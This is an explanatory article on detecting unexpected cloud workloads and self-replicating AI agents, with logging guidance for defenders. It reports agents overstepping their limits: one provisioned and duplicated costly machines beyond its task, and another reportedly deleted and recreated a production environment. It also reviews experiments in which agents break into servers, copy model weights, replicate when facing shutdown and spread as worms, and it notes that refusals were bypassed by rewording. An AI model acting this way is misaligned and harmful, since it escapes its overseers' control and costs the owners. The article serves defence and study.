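# Detecting Rapidly Replicating AI Agents and Unexpected Cloud Workloads in Enterprise Systems

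## Unexpected workloads and what they can mean

An unexpected workload is a program running on an organisation's computers, rented or owned, that the people responsible for those computers did not plan. A workload can be anything from a program that occupies a whole machine for a year to a single function that runs for a few seconds. Companies that rent from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google start and stop workloads all day, mostly through software with no person watching, and some of these workloads are unexpected. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, add to the number because an agent with the right permissions can start workloads, including further agents.

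Suppose that at 02:40 on a Sunday, the on-call engineer gets an alert that an account named build-runner has started forty virtual machines in ten minutes. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. It runs on a larger physical computer, and the cloud provider rents it out by the hour or second. The company's build system uses build-runner to compile and test new code. This makes the account a non-human identity, a term for the accounts, roles, keys and tokens that software, including AI agents, uses to act. On a normal weekday, build-runner starts two or three machines. That is its baseline, the recorded normal pattern against which the company compares new activity.

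Build-runner sent its forty requests to the control plane, the interface through which people and programs create, change and delete cloud resources. The control plane, which is separate from whatever runs on those resources, logged each request. A creation event is a log record that someone requested or started a virtual machine, a container or an agent. The alarm was based on a count of creation events, so the engineer knows who requested the machines and when, but not yet what the machines are doing.

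New machines may be there to run smaller units of work, such as containers. A container is a package holding a program and the files it needs, and many containers can share one machine. Kubernetes is the most widely used system for scheduling containers. It picks the machine for each one and restarts those that fail. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026) describes a Kubernetes cluster as a set of nodes that exist to run pods, which are the actual units of work. In a cloud, the nodes are usually virtual machines. An autoscaler is software that adds or removes copies of a service as load changes, within set limits. Some autoscalers add pods and others add nodes, so a rush of customers can cause a burst of new machines without anyone requesting them. An agent instance is one running copy of an AI agent, with its own task, tools and credentials. One machine can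 run many agent instances, and forty new machines could be running hundreds of them or none.

### Four explanations for one alarm

Someone may have planned the forty machines without telling the person on call. For example, a team might have moved a load test to Sunday night to avoid disrupting customers. The machines will disappear within hours if they were started for a temporary job, or stay if they belong to a new service. Either way, planned work usually leaves a ticket, an owner's name attached to the machines, or a change to the declared state (the approved configuration of what should be running). A search or a phone call is often enough to find out whether the machines were planned.

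A fault can create workloads that nobody intended. For example, a script may request a machine, get no reply in time and request another, even though the first request succeeded. Kubernetes can enter a similar loop. It compares the number of pods a service should have with the number it counts, and it identifies those pods by their labels. If a label is wrong, new pods aren't counted, so Kubernetes keeps starting more. In *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (2024), Barletta, Cinque and colleagues deliberately caused endless spawning by corrupting a service's stored data. Of about 9,000 errors they injected into a test cluster, roughly 24% left a service with too many or too few resources, and 3% froze or brought down the whole cluster. In more than 85% of the experiments, Kubernetes gave the user no error message.

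Those percentages describe errors that researchers introduced deliberately, so they cannot show how often the same errors happen by accident. For real failures, the team had 81 accounts that companies had chosen to publish. In one, which resembles the Sunday alarm, nodes on Google's Kubernetes service were running their applications properly but could not report that they were healthy, and the autoscaler deleted and recreated them in large numbers. An engineer looking only at creation events would have seen many new machines that nobody had ordered.

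A fault continues until it hits a quota (a hard limit on how much computing an account or identity may hold) or until somebody notices it, which can take a long time. Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* relays a Financial Times report about an Amazon team that used a language model to match authors to product listings. The project went 860% over budget, and nobody noticed the overrun for five months. The money was spent on calls to the model rather than on new machines, but the case illustrates how long a fault can go unnoticed even in a company well equipped to monitor its own spending.

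An AI agent may have started the machines because it went beyond its task. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that the network engineer Lan Tian documented. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network whose members mostly run very small servers. The agent chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers, to scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare. It then applied its deployment template repeatedly and duplicated the whole set. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS afterwards reduced to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

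The DN42 agent multiplied its equipment. Self-replication is narrower and means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself, including the model or access to one, on additional computing resources. Researchers have produced this in experiments. A copy needs a machine that stays running and a model it can reach. It may not have a task that would shut it down on completion, so it would presumably run until someone removed it or its credentials expired.

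The workload may also belong to an intruder who wants computing that somebody else pays for. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes the closest real match to the Sunday alarm, a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The attackers held valid credentials with near-administrator powers. They looked up how many machines each account could hold, then sent trial requests that tested their permissions without starting anything. Ten minutes after getting in, they were running software that mined cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by doing large amounts of computation. They set up 14 autoscaling groups, each with a target of 20 machines and a ceiling of 999. That makes 280 machines at the outset and nearly 14,000 at the ceiling, though quotas would normally stop the growth far earlier. To stay longer, they switched on deletion protection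 for the machines they launched, so a responder had to switch it off before removing them. AWS wrote the account partly to promote its own detection service, GuardDuty, but the sequence of requests is specific enough to be useful.

Intruders also create machines to get around access controls. According to MITRE's *Create Cloud Instance*, a new machine may escape the firewall rules and permissions that cover existing ones, so an attacker can copy a disk, attach the copy to a new machine with looser rules and read the data there. This takes only one machine, so an alarm set at forty would not fire.

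The four explanations can overlap. In the DN42 incident, an agent exceeded its task and there was also a repetition fault, and an intruder could work through an agent too. Both faults in the DN42 case are examples of runaway deployment, in which a workload keeps growing or repeating beyond what its owner intended, with or without an attacker. The name build-runner is only the last link in the lineage of the forty machines, which is the chain of processes, identities and requests that led to their creation. The engineer needs the whole lineage to tell the explanations apart.

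### Why creating machines became a security signal

Security teams were watching for new machines long before AI agents arrived, because of cryptocurrency mining. Microsoft, in an account of its incident investigations, used 2023 figures to show that mining on rented cloud processors costs more than it earns. It is therefore profitable only when someone else pays for the computing. Some miners abused free trials. Others took over a legitimate customer's account, which gave them that customer's quota and made their requests look like ordinary administration. In attacks that Microsoft observed, victims incurred more than $300,000 in computing fees.

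MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has listed resource hijacking in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, since April 2019. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019) defines the technique as using the resources of co-opted systems for resource-intensive tasks. These include mining cryptocurrency, selling a victim's bandwidth to proxy networks, generating text messages for profit and sending spam through a victim's cloud messaging service. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), a separate entry added later, covers stolen computing and lists groups and malicious programs known for it. One of these groups, TeamTNT, put mining software into containers and Kubernetes clusters.

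Both entries say that preventive controls do little against the technique because it abuses features that systems are meant to have. A company that rents machines on demand, for example, has to let some people create them. Defenders therefore have to rely on detection, which is easier with miners because they have to start a great deal of computing before anyone closes the account, and working that quickly leaves a pattern. In one case Microsoft described, the attacker did all the provisioning within three hours, using identities that had never created a machine before. They requested graphics processors, which mine faster, in an environment that had never used any, and placed them in regions where the company did no business. Microsoft's investigators concluded that automated deployment of this kind almost always produces an unusual pattern.

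That conclusion depends on the victim's ordinary activity being slower and more regular than the thief's. This was a fair assumption for many companies in 2023.

### What agents change

Autoscalers and build systems were creating machines quickly long before agents existed, but they follow written rules, so their owner can predict when they will act and within what limits. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, which may include starting machines. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports research by the security company Forcepoint, which warns that one simple request to an agent can trigger tens or hundreds of further operations without any attacker involved. Forcepoint sells security products and so has an interest in the warning, but the DN42 case supports it.

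Agents also tend to work with permissions set up for a person or for another purpose. An example is a disputed interruption at AWS in December 2025, which PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* summarises from Financial Times reporting. The newspaper's sources said that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon answered that the cause was misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that only one service in one Chinese region was affected. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an agent acting with an engineer's permissions can do anything those permissions mistakenly allow. The log may show the deletions and creations under the engineer's name only.

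All this makes it less reliable to judge a machine by the account that started it. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2025) recommends that defenders suspect machines started by rarely used or newly created accounts, and exempt known automation. Build-runner is known automation, so if an agent begins to work through that account, or an intruder steals its key, the exemption covers them as well.

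Security professionals disagree about whether this is a new problem. Ryan McCurdy, a vice-president at the software vendor Liquibase, thinks it is. He told Global Security Mag, in *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, that agents are "a different kind of insider threat" because they can be attacked and can also act inside the company. A compromised agent may be doing exactly what its permissions allow, so checking permissions will not expose it. McCurdy would instead control the change itself, regardless of who or what requests it. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, also finds traditional controls insufficient for software that improvises with legitimate credentials.

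Aviv Nahum, co-founder of the vendor Above Security, disagrees in SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026): "AI isn't a new insider risk category." In his view, agents expose security programmes that never had a way to find out why anyone was performing a task. He reports that Phil Venables, formerly head of information security at Goldman Sachs and at Google Cloud, sees no need for a second programme for agents, since the same question applies to people and agents: what are they doing, and should anyone care? Cosgrove's *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, takes a middle position. Based on early accounts, it describes the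 operator's speed and autonomy as new and the techniques as familiar.

Vendors on both sides have something to sell, and none of these pieces offers measurements. The second camp has the stronger case on remedies, at least for workloads. In the mining campaign of November 2025, scripts with valid credentials created machines as fast as any agent would, and the controls that would have contained the DN42 agent (a cap on machine size, an alarm on creation events) have existed for years. McCurdy's camp is more convincing about baselines. If an account has started three machines a day for two years, forty in one day is clearly unusual. But an agent whose tasks differ every day may never establish a pattern, and comparison with past behaviour, which caught the miners, would then be much less useful.

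### Copies on new machines and on machines already running

The discussion so far assumes that an unexpected workload appears as a new machine. AWS logs a request for a machine within minutes, according to InfoQ, while the cost appears in billing data as much as a day later. A company with an alarm on machine creation events would have caught the DN42 agent during its first duplications.

Suppose instead that build-runner started no machines, and an agent on one existing machine launched thirty-nine more copies of itself there as ordinary processes. These launches don't go through the cloud control plane, so the provider's log holds no creation event and the alarm doesn't go off, even though there are as many agent instances running as there were machines in the original example. Containers are an intermediate case. Creating a pod on an existing node goes through Kubernetes, which has its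 own control plane and can log the request, but the cloud provider's log shows a new machine only if the nodes fill up and an autoscaler adds more.

For stolen computing, MITRE distinguishes a sudden spike in resource use on legitimate virtual machines from the unauthorised creation of new ones. To see activity inside a legitimate machine, a defender needs software that observes processes on the machine itself. AWS strongly recommends such monitoring for virtual machines, and its service for linking the stages of an attack on container clusters does not work without it. Even with this monitoring, a spike is a better sign of miners than of agents. Mining keeps every processor busy, whereas an agent instance whose model runs elsewhere spends much of its time waiting for replies, so a few dozen instances might barely increase resource use.

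Agents' calls to the model may be easier to find. AWS can log these calls within minutes, and they matter even when no agent is involved. InfoQ describes a three-person agency, with a normal AWS bill of $10 to $15 a month, that was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had stolen access keys from one of its machines and used them to call Anthropic's Claude models, which did not require starting any machines.

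## What experiments show about AI agents that copy themselves

The attackers who ran up a $14,000 bill on an agency's stolen keys could call Claude only until somebody cancelled those keys. A self-replicating agent has the same weakness if its copies depend on a model that a provider runs, because the provider can cut off their access. In most of the experiments described here, the agents copy a model along with themselves, so nobody can shut down all the copies from one place.

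A complete copy of such an agent consists of the model's weights, a harness and a prompt. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they take up many gigabytes. The harness is the program that carries out the model's commands on the machine and returns the results. The prompt contains the agent's instructions. Meta, Alibaba and others publish the weights of some models, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send requests to the model.

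### The traces a copy leaves

A copy that carries its own model has to get through four stages, and each can leave a trace.

| Stage | Possible trace | Ordinary activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a machine | One machine scans many addresses it has never contacted before | Inventory tools and security scanners |
| Gaining execution | A new login from an unfamiliar machine, then a switch to administrator rights | Engineers doing maintenance |
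| Setting up the model | A transfer of many gigabytes, then a new inference server (a program that loads a model and answers requests) | A machine-learning team deploying a model |
| Continuing from the new host | Sustained use of the graphics processor (GPU), with new scans and logins coming from this machine | Deployment tools that work through a list of machines |

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026), lists most of these signals and explains why a simple rule would miss many copies. The researchers' agents moved about 119 gigabytes of weights in four ways, and each copy had its own folder names, start-up scripts and settings. In a minority of runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, although nobody had suggested it. Machine-learning engineers use that site every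 day, and such a download moves no large file between the company's own machines.

A company that runs its own models will regularly see most of these traces individually, so the order in which they appear is more informative. If a machine receives a login from an unfamiliar source, takes in a hundred gigabytes of data, starts a model and then begins logging in to other machines, maintenance is an unlikely explanation. To reconstruct that order, a defender has to link records from the network, the login system and the machine.

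The Sunday alarm would not have gone off in any of the experiments below, because the agents copied themselves onto machines that were already running. An agent could also rent a machine for its copy, and that request would reach the control plane. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers renting machines. Models at the time used computing providers' interfaces well but struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and keep their access to it. AISI tested the steps separately and did not claim that an agent able to do each one could complete them all in sequence.

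### Copying on request

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made an early claim of full self-replication in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). They gave each model a harness with access to the operating system and told it to make a working copy of itself. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In one scenario, the agent had to copy itself when it detected that it was about to be shut down. In another, it had to instruct its copy to make a further copy.

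When files were missing or programs conflicted, the agents stopped the conflicting processes or restarted the machine. Defenders might therefore see an unexplained restart before a working copy exists.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in a follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. They say they followed the same protocol that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used when they found minimal risk in their own models.

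The Fudan experiments are evidence about whether AI agents can set up a copy of a model, not whether they can find or enter a machine to put it on. The agents followed the researchers' instructions and, as Air and colleagues point out about the 2025 study, already had access to the machine that would hold the copy. These results fall well short of supporting the 2024 paper's warning that AI systems might form a species and collude against people.

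### Adding the break-in

Air and colleagues also required their agents to break into the target. They set up two containers on a GPU server, connected by an isolated network. The agent ran in one container, and the other held a web application that the researchers had built with a single, simple weakness and with login details stored inside it. A single prompt named the target and told the agent to get in, take the login details and install a full copy of the model and harness. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered a request. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt.

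The best-known result is the rise from 6% to 81% in less than a year between two releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The paper's step-by-step counts show where the rise came from:

| Model and release | Runs without a refusal | Full control of target | Weights obtained | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
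| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Opus 4 took control of the target every time, so breaking in was never the obstacle on these easy targets. All of the improvement came in moving the weights and getting a server to run, the steps that also leave the largest traces. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, says the trajectory is what is really new. For defenders, this improvement presumably also means fewer abandoned transfers and crashed servers to notice.

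The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5 122B reached 19% on two GPUs, and the smaller Qwen3.6 27B reached 33% on one. These percentages exclude refusals, which were common. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 15%. But refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the task could get past them.

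The agents running on Claude and GPT models installed a different model, Qwen3.5 122B, instead of copying their own. An agent that reaches its model through an API cannot download that model's weights, so the researchers placed Qwen's weights on the starting machine. The copy is therefore a weaker agent than the one that made it. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, but the Qwen agent it installs succeeds in 19% on the same target, so it would be wrong to compound the 81% over several generations.

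The provider of the original model also can't stop the copies. Anthropic could stop an Opus agent by closing the account behind it, but the Qwen copies would keep running. Watching for unexpected calls to commercial models works well against stolen keys, but it would reveal only the original agent and miss all of its copies.

The team used the open-weight models to test whether copies could copy themselves again. It saved each successful copy of Qwen3.5 122B and restarted from that copy against a new target with a different weakness. The success rate was 9% at the second target and 6% at the third. In a separate run without containers, Qwen3.6 27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, from a single prompt. The researchers had rented the machines, planted the weaknesses and set up each machine to direct the model to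 the next. They ended the run after three copies.

Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop. Neither figure includes time spent finding a target, because the prompt specified it. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with a large enough GPU. Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main bottleneck but did not test it.

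### A worm that finds its own targets

A worm is malware that spreads between computers without human help. Older worms exploit a fixed list of weaknesses, so patching those weaknesses stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2026) describes a worm that uses an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single GPU, to work out a separate approach for each machine.

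The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows machines and internet-connected devices, each seeded with common, real-world vulnerabilities. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 hosts, or 62% of the network. That is about three new machines a day, far slower than Palisade's chain, but unlike Palisade's agents, the worm had to find its targets. The longest line of descent was seven generations.

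The worm's design matters more for detection than its speed does. On a host with a GPU, it installs its own copy of the model. On a weaker host, such as a small connected device, it installs only the agent program, which sends its queries to an infected GPU machine. Installing only the agent transfers no model weights and uses no GPU on the new host, so it would not trigger an alarm set for hundred-gigabyte transfers. A defender might instead notice steady traffic between two machines that have no reason to communicate, such as a camera and a GPU server.

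The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, such as covering its tracks or limiting its traffic, so a criminal's version could be harder to detect. The worm may also have spread more easily than it would in a company that patches promptly, because every host in the test network had a planted weakness. Even prompt patching has limits, though, because the worm read published advisories during the run and exploited three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. The preprint was still under peer review when it appeared, and the team restricts access to the code, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the runs.

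### Cheap devices in place of GPU servers

Palisade's and Toronto's agents both needed machines with GPUs. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team considered whether an agent could copy itself without such machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) concludes that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. The researchers tested the parts of this process separately.

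Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, got an inference server running on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from NVIDIA's small Jetson Nano boards to a Google accelerator. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* adds that the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation left notes for the next.

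The team had to spread a larger model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, over fifteen TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and got 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a thousand tokens, perhaps a page and a half of text, would take 43 minutes. According to Centrum.cz, the smaller model would take 28 to 51 hours to set up inference and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. Each round of copying would therefore take one to two days at best, and Zhou and Freeman estimate that such a replicator would take days to double in number. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies by Anthropic's estimate, with the combined power of at most 40 or so high-end GPUs.

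The network test used eight Google Cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with an open debugging port that required no authentication. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models tested could do this unaided. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices could not hold it, and that it installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. Palisade's arrangement for Claude and GPT similarly had a strong agent set up a weak one from elsewhere.

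The models that can complete the sequence are too big for the devices, and those that fit make mistakes when they combine the steps. The claim that self-replication is months away is therefore a forecast. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate.

In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and does not accept that a small model on cheap televisions amounts to a security crisis.

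Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he objects to Anthropic's demonstration because it showed a trivial entry into an emulated network. He also considers "self-replicating" a misnomer for a model split over many devices, because it does not copy itself whole onto each new one. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely put a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

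Anthropic had already conceded the point about entry and, for that reason, called the result an upper bound on real-world success in its post, as quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Neither Geo News nor Engadget reports a reply from Anthropic to Martin or Bailey.

Both critics are right that the post does not show a small model spreading by itself. The Toronto preprint is better evidence, since its worm used a model that runs on a single GPU and had to deal with many different weaknesses. The preprint also partly fits Bailey's prediction, because on hosts without a GPU the worm is a small program that depends on a model running elsewhere.

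Anthropic's advice to defenders is mostly familiar, including hardening devices and preparing for replicators that nobody manages to remove completely. Anthropic also recommends that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict them to a short list of safe websites. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that this kind of quarantine cleared 92% of Mirai botnet infections in 14 days, compared with 74% without notification. A company can quarantine a suspect device on its own network by moving it to a segment where it can reach almost nothing.

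### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments shows an agent copying itself inside a company that patches its software, monitors its systems and segments its network so that each machine can reach only the few others it needs. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no web-application firewall, rate limiting, intrusion detection or security software on the machine. Guan and colleagues planted the vulnerabilities that their worm exploited, and they propose network isolation to slow it. Anthropic left its port open. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

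The researchers also set the agents up to replicate. There is less evidence that agents do so without being asked. Air and colleagues cite AISI, which reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, and Zhang and colleagues, who saw attempts from over half of the models they tested under operational pressure. This should not reassure defenders much, because a criminal can instruct an agent to replicate.

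The experiments also didn't measure detection. Palisade's milestones run from finding the web application to producing a copy that responds. The Toronto team counted vulnerabilities, hosts and generations, and Anthropic and Fudan counted completed set-ups and copies. A defender can't tell from these figures whether an alarm would have gone off, or how many copies would have existed by the time it did.

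Air and colleagues argue that agents would copy themselves faster than defenders could detect them. They compare their figure of 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant's 2024 report. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, including slow ones that move very little data. A web server that suddenly receives 119 gigabytes and starts a language model should be easier to spot. The same activity might not stand out on a cluster where engineers load new models every day.

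## Recording every virtual machine, container and agent that starts

An alarm can react only to starts that a log has recorded. No single log covers machines, containers and agents, so a company has to combine several. It first lists every cloud account it pays for and every region (a provider's group of data centres in one part of the world) that those accounts could use. It then switches on the logs in the table below and sends copies to a separate account, where an intruder who takes over build-runner can't delete them.

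Log delays matter because the miners of November 2025 were at work ten minutes after getting in. Most of the delays in the table come from three AWS documents, *Working with CloudTrail log files*, *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs* and *Flow log records*, and from the China edition of Microsoft's Azure documentation. AWS does not guarantee any of its figures. The billing delay comes from InfoQ.

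| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud audit log | Requests to create machines, functions and other cloud resources | Programs and agents started inside a running machine | AWS: about 5 minutes on average. Microsoft: 3 to 20 minutes |
| Kubernetes audit log | Requests to create pods | Programs started inside an existing container | AWS: a few minutes |
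| Process records | Each program that starts on a machine, and what launched it | Machines without monitoring software; separate agents inside one process | Microsoft: mostly under 1 minute to upload |
| Network flow records | Machines that send or receive traffic | Silent machines; separate agents behind one address | AWS: up to 10 minutes to collect, then 5 to 10 to deliver |
| Agent platform logs | Agent instances, their tasks and the tools they use | Agents started outside the platform | Differs by platform |
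| Billing data | Anything the provider charges for | Who started it; agents on machines already paid for | Up to a day |

### Setting up each source

According to AWS, each entry in CloudTrail, its audit log, gives the identity behind a request, the time, the source address, the details of the request and the reply. The company sets up a "trail" to choose which entries to keep, and CloudTrail delivers only those that match the trail's settings. To record new machines, the trail has to include management events, AWS's name for requests to the control plane. Creating a serverless function is also a management event, but each run of it is a data event, so a trail without data events would record the function's creation but not its runs.

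The security company Tracebit measured CloudTrail's delay and found the five-minute figure accurate. With that delay, a defender would have seen the miners' first requests while they were still setting up. In a similar attack on Azure, if the log took the full 20 minutes, mining would have been under way for ten minutes before the defender saw the first requests.

Kubernetes records nothing in its audit log until someone writes rules for it. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the default level is None, and the first rule that matches a request determines how much is logged. If an engineer adds a rule near the top to stop logging an account that generates too many entries, that rule may therefore hide every pod the account creates, regardless of later rules. The Metadata level records who requested what and when, but omits the request body, which names the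 image (the packaged file from which a container starts). On AWS's managed Kubernetes service, the audit log is off by default, according to the security company Trend Micro. AWS's *Auditing and logging* recommends turning it on and warns that the customer pays for the storage.

Monitoring software on each machine records every program that starts, with its command line, its user and the program that launched it. These records would have revealed the thirty-nine extra agents in the earlier example. Azure's monitoring software also sends a heartbeat, a short signal that it is working, once a minute. An engineer can compare the heartbeats with the cloud audit log to find machines that have a creation event but no heartbeat. Such a machine has stopped or is running unmonitored.

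Network flow records summarise which addresses exchanged traffic, when, and how many bytes. They would show a 119-gigabyte transfer of model weights like the one in Palisade's experiments. AWS's default format identifies the network interface but not the machine it belongs to, so the company should choose a custom format that includes the machine's identifier. It should do this at the outset, because the format can't be changed later without deleting the flow log and creating a new one, according to AWS's *Flow log limitations*. The records leave out some revealing traffic, such as lookups through Amazon's own name server, which would show what outside services a program was trying to reach. They also leave out requests to the metadata address, where programs on a machine can collect its cloud credentials.

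An agent platform is software that starts agents and connects them to models and tools. Its log can show which agent instance acted and on what task, which the other sources rarely do. The delay before entries appear varies by platform. Michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* quotes Microsoft as giving 60 to 90 minutes for core Microsoft 365 services such as email and file storage, but that wording dates from 2022 and doesn't refer to agents. A company can measure the delay on its own platform by starting a test agent and timing how long the log entry takes to appear.

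Billing data arrives too late to stop a fast intruder, but it covers accounts and regions where nobody set up logging, because the provider charges for usage there too.

Logs switched on during an incident may arrive too late. Microsoft tells customers to expect a 24-hour delay before its identity logs reach a new storage account or security system, and up to three days before they reach its log-analysis service.

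### What each record should contain

The sources use different names for the same things, so the company copies their entries into one format. The two invented records below are from an ordinary Tuesday at the company with the Sunday alarm. Build-runner starts a machine to test new code, and an agent then starts on that machine to find out why a test failed.

| Field | Virtual machine | Agent instance |
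|---|---|---|
| Identifier | vm-0142 | agent-5f21 |
| Time of start | 14:02:11 | 14:09:30 |
| Time the entry arrived | 14:06:40 | 14:09:52 |
| Creator | build-runner | test-coordinator, another agent |
| Credential used | One-hour session token for build-runner | 30-minute token that can read code and test results |
| Source address | 10.20.4.17, the build server | 10.20.7.52, which is vm-0142, process 3127 |
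| Region | Ireland | Ireland; the model runs on an outside service in the United States |
| Size | 4 processors, 16 GB of memory, no GPU | At most 2 million tokens and no further agents |
| Image | build-base, version 212 | Harness 3.8, prompt 14, and the model's name and version |
| Parent request | Build job 88213, started by an engineer's code change | Build job 88213, through agent-5f1e |
| Owner | Developer tools team | Developer tools team |
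| Expiry | 16:02 the same day | 14:39, or when the task ends |

Most of the machine's record comes directly from the cloud audit log. The log usually doesn't include the owner or expiry time, so the company has to require the machine's creator to add them as tags, which are labels attached to a resource. If vm-0142 is still running at 16:03, after its expiry time, an engineer knows something is wrong without having to know what the machine does.

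The parent request is the hardest field to fill. When an autoscaler adds a machine, or Kubernetes adds a pod to a service, the log lists the autoscaler or a part of Kubernetes as the creator. The engineer has to find the earlier request, made by a person or by software, that raised the target number of machines or pods. Companies can make this easier by giving every job an identifier and including it in each request the job causes. Build job 88213 appears in both records for this reason, so an engineer can trace the agent back to a code change.

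The creator field shows whose credential was used to make the request, but not who used it. Distinguishing the rightful user from a thief requires separate proof of the workload's identity.

Each record needs both the time of the event and the time its entry arrived, because entries don't arrive in the order of the events. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns of this, and an engineer who sorted by arrival time might see a machine before the job that requested it. In Azure, if an entry arrives more than two days after the event, Microsoft's logging service replaces the time of the event with the time of arrival. After a long outage, a backlog of old starts could therefore look like a burst of new ones.

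### Why agents are harder to count than machines

Virtual machines are easier to count consistently than agents because a cloud provider gives each machine its own identifier and charges for it. One process can run several agent instances, switching between them while each waits for a response from its model, but the process records show only one start. Agents on the same machine also usually share its network address. Other agents run on an outside company's service and start nothing on the customer's machines, so the customer sees only their logins and requests.

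Counting credentials can miss agents, because agents often borrow them. Help Net Security's *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (2026) reports data from the vendor BlueFlag Security on how software companies manage access to their code. Coding assistants work under a developer's identity, so their changes may appear under that person's name unless a tag or other metadata marks them. A typical organisation in BlueFlag's data used about seven AI coding tools, and some used more than 30. BlueFlag found unapproved agents in 83% of the organisations, most of which had no list of approved tools.

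Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries for a report it released in November 2026. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that 53% said their logs record agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token. Two in five organisations could not reconstruct what an agent had done, and the share was 46% in financial services. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) adds that 43% had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval in the previous 12 months.

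These figures depend heavily on how the questions were worded. Riley writes that the two in five "are unable" to reconstruct an agent's actions, while Help Net Security writes that they "have been unable", which could mean one failed attempt. Both report that only 9% of organisations can automatically discover and classify AI that nobody governs. DQ Channels' *Palo Alto Networks report highlights sensitive data exposure as top AI risk* reports that 45% can discover at least some of it, a figure less useful for selling discovery tools.

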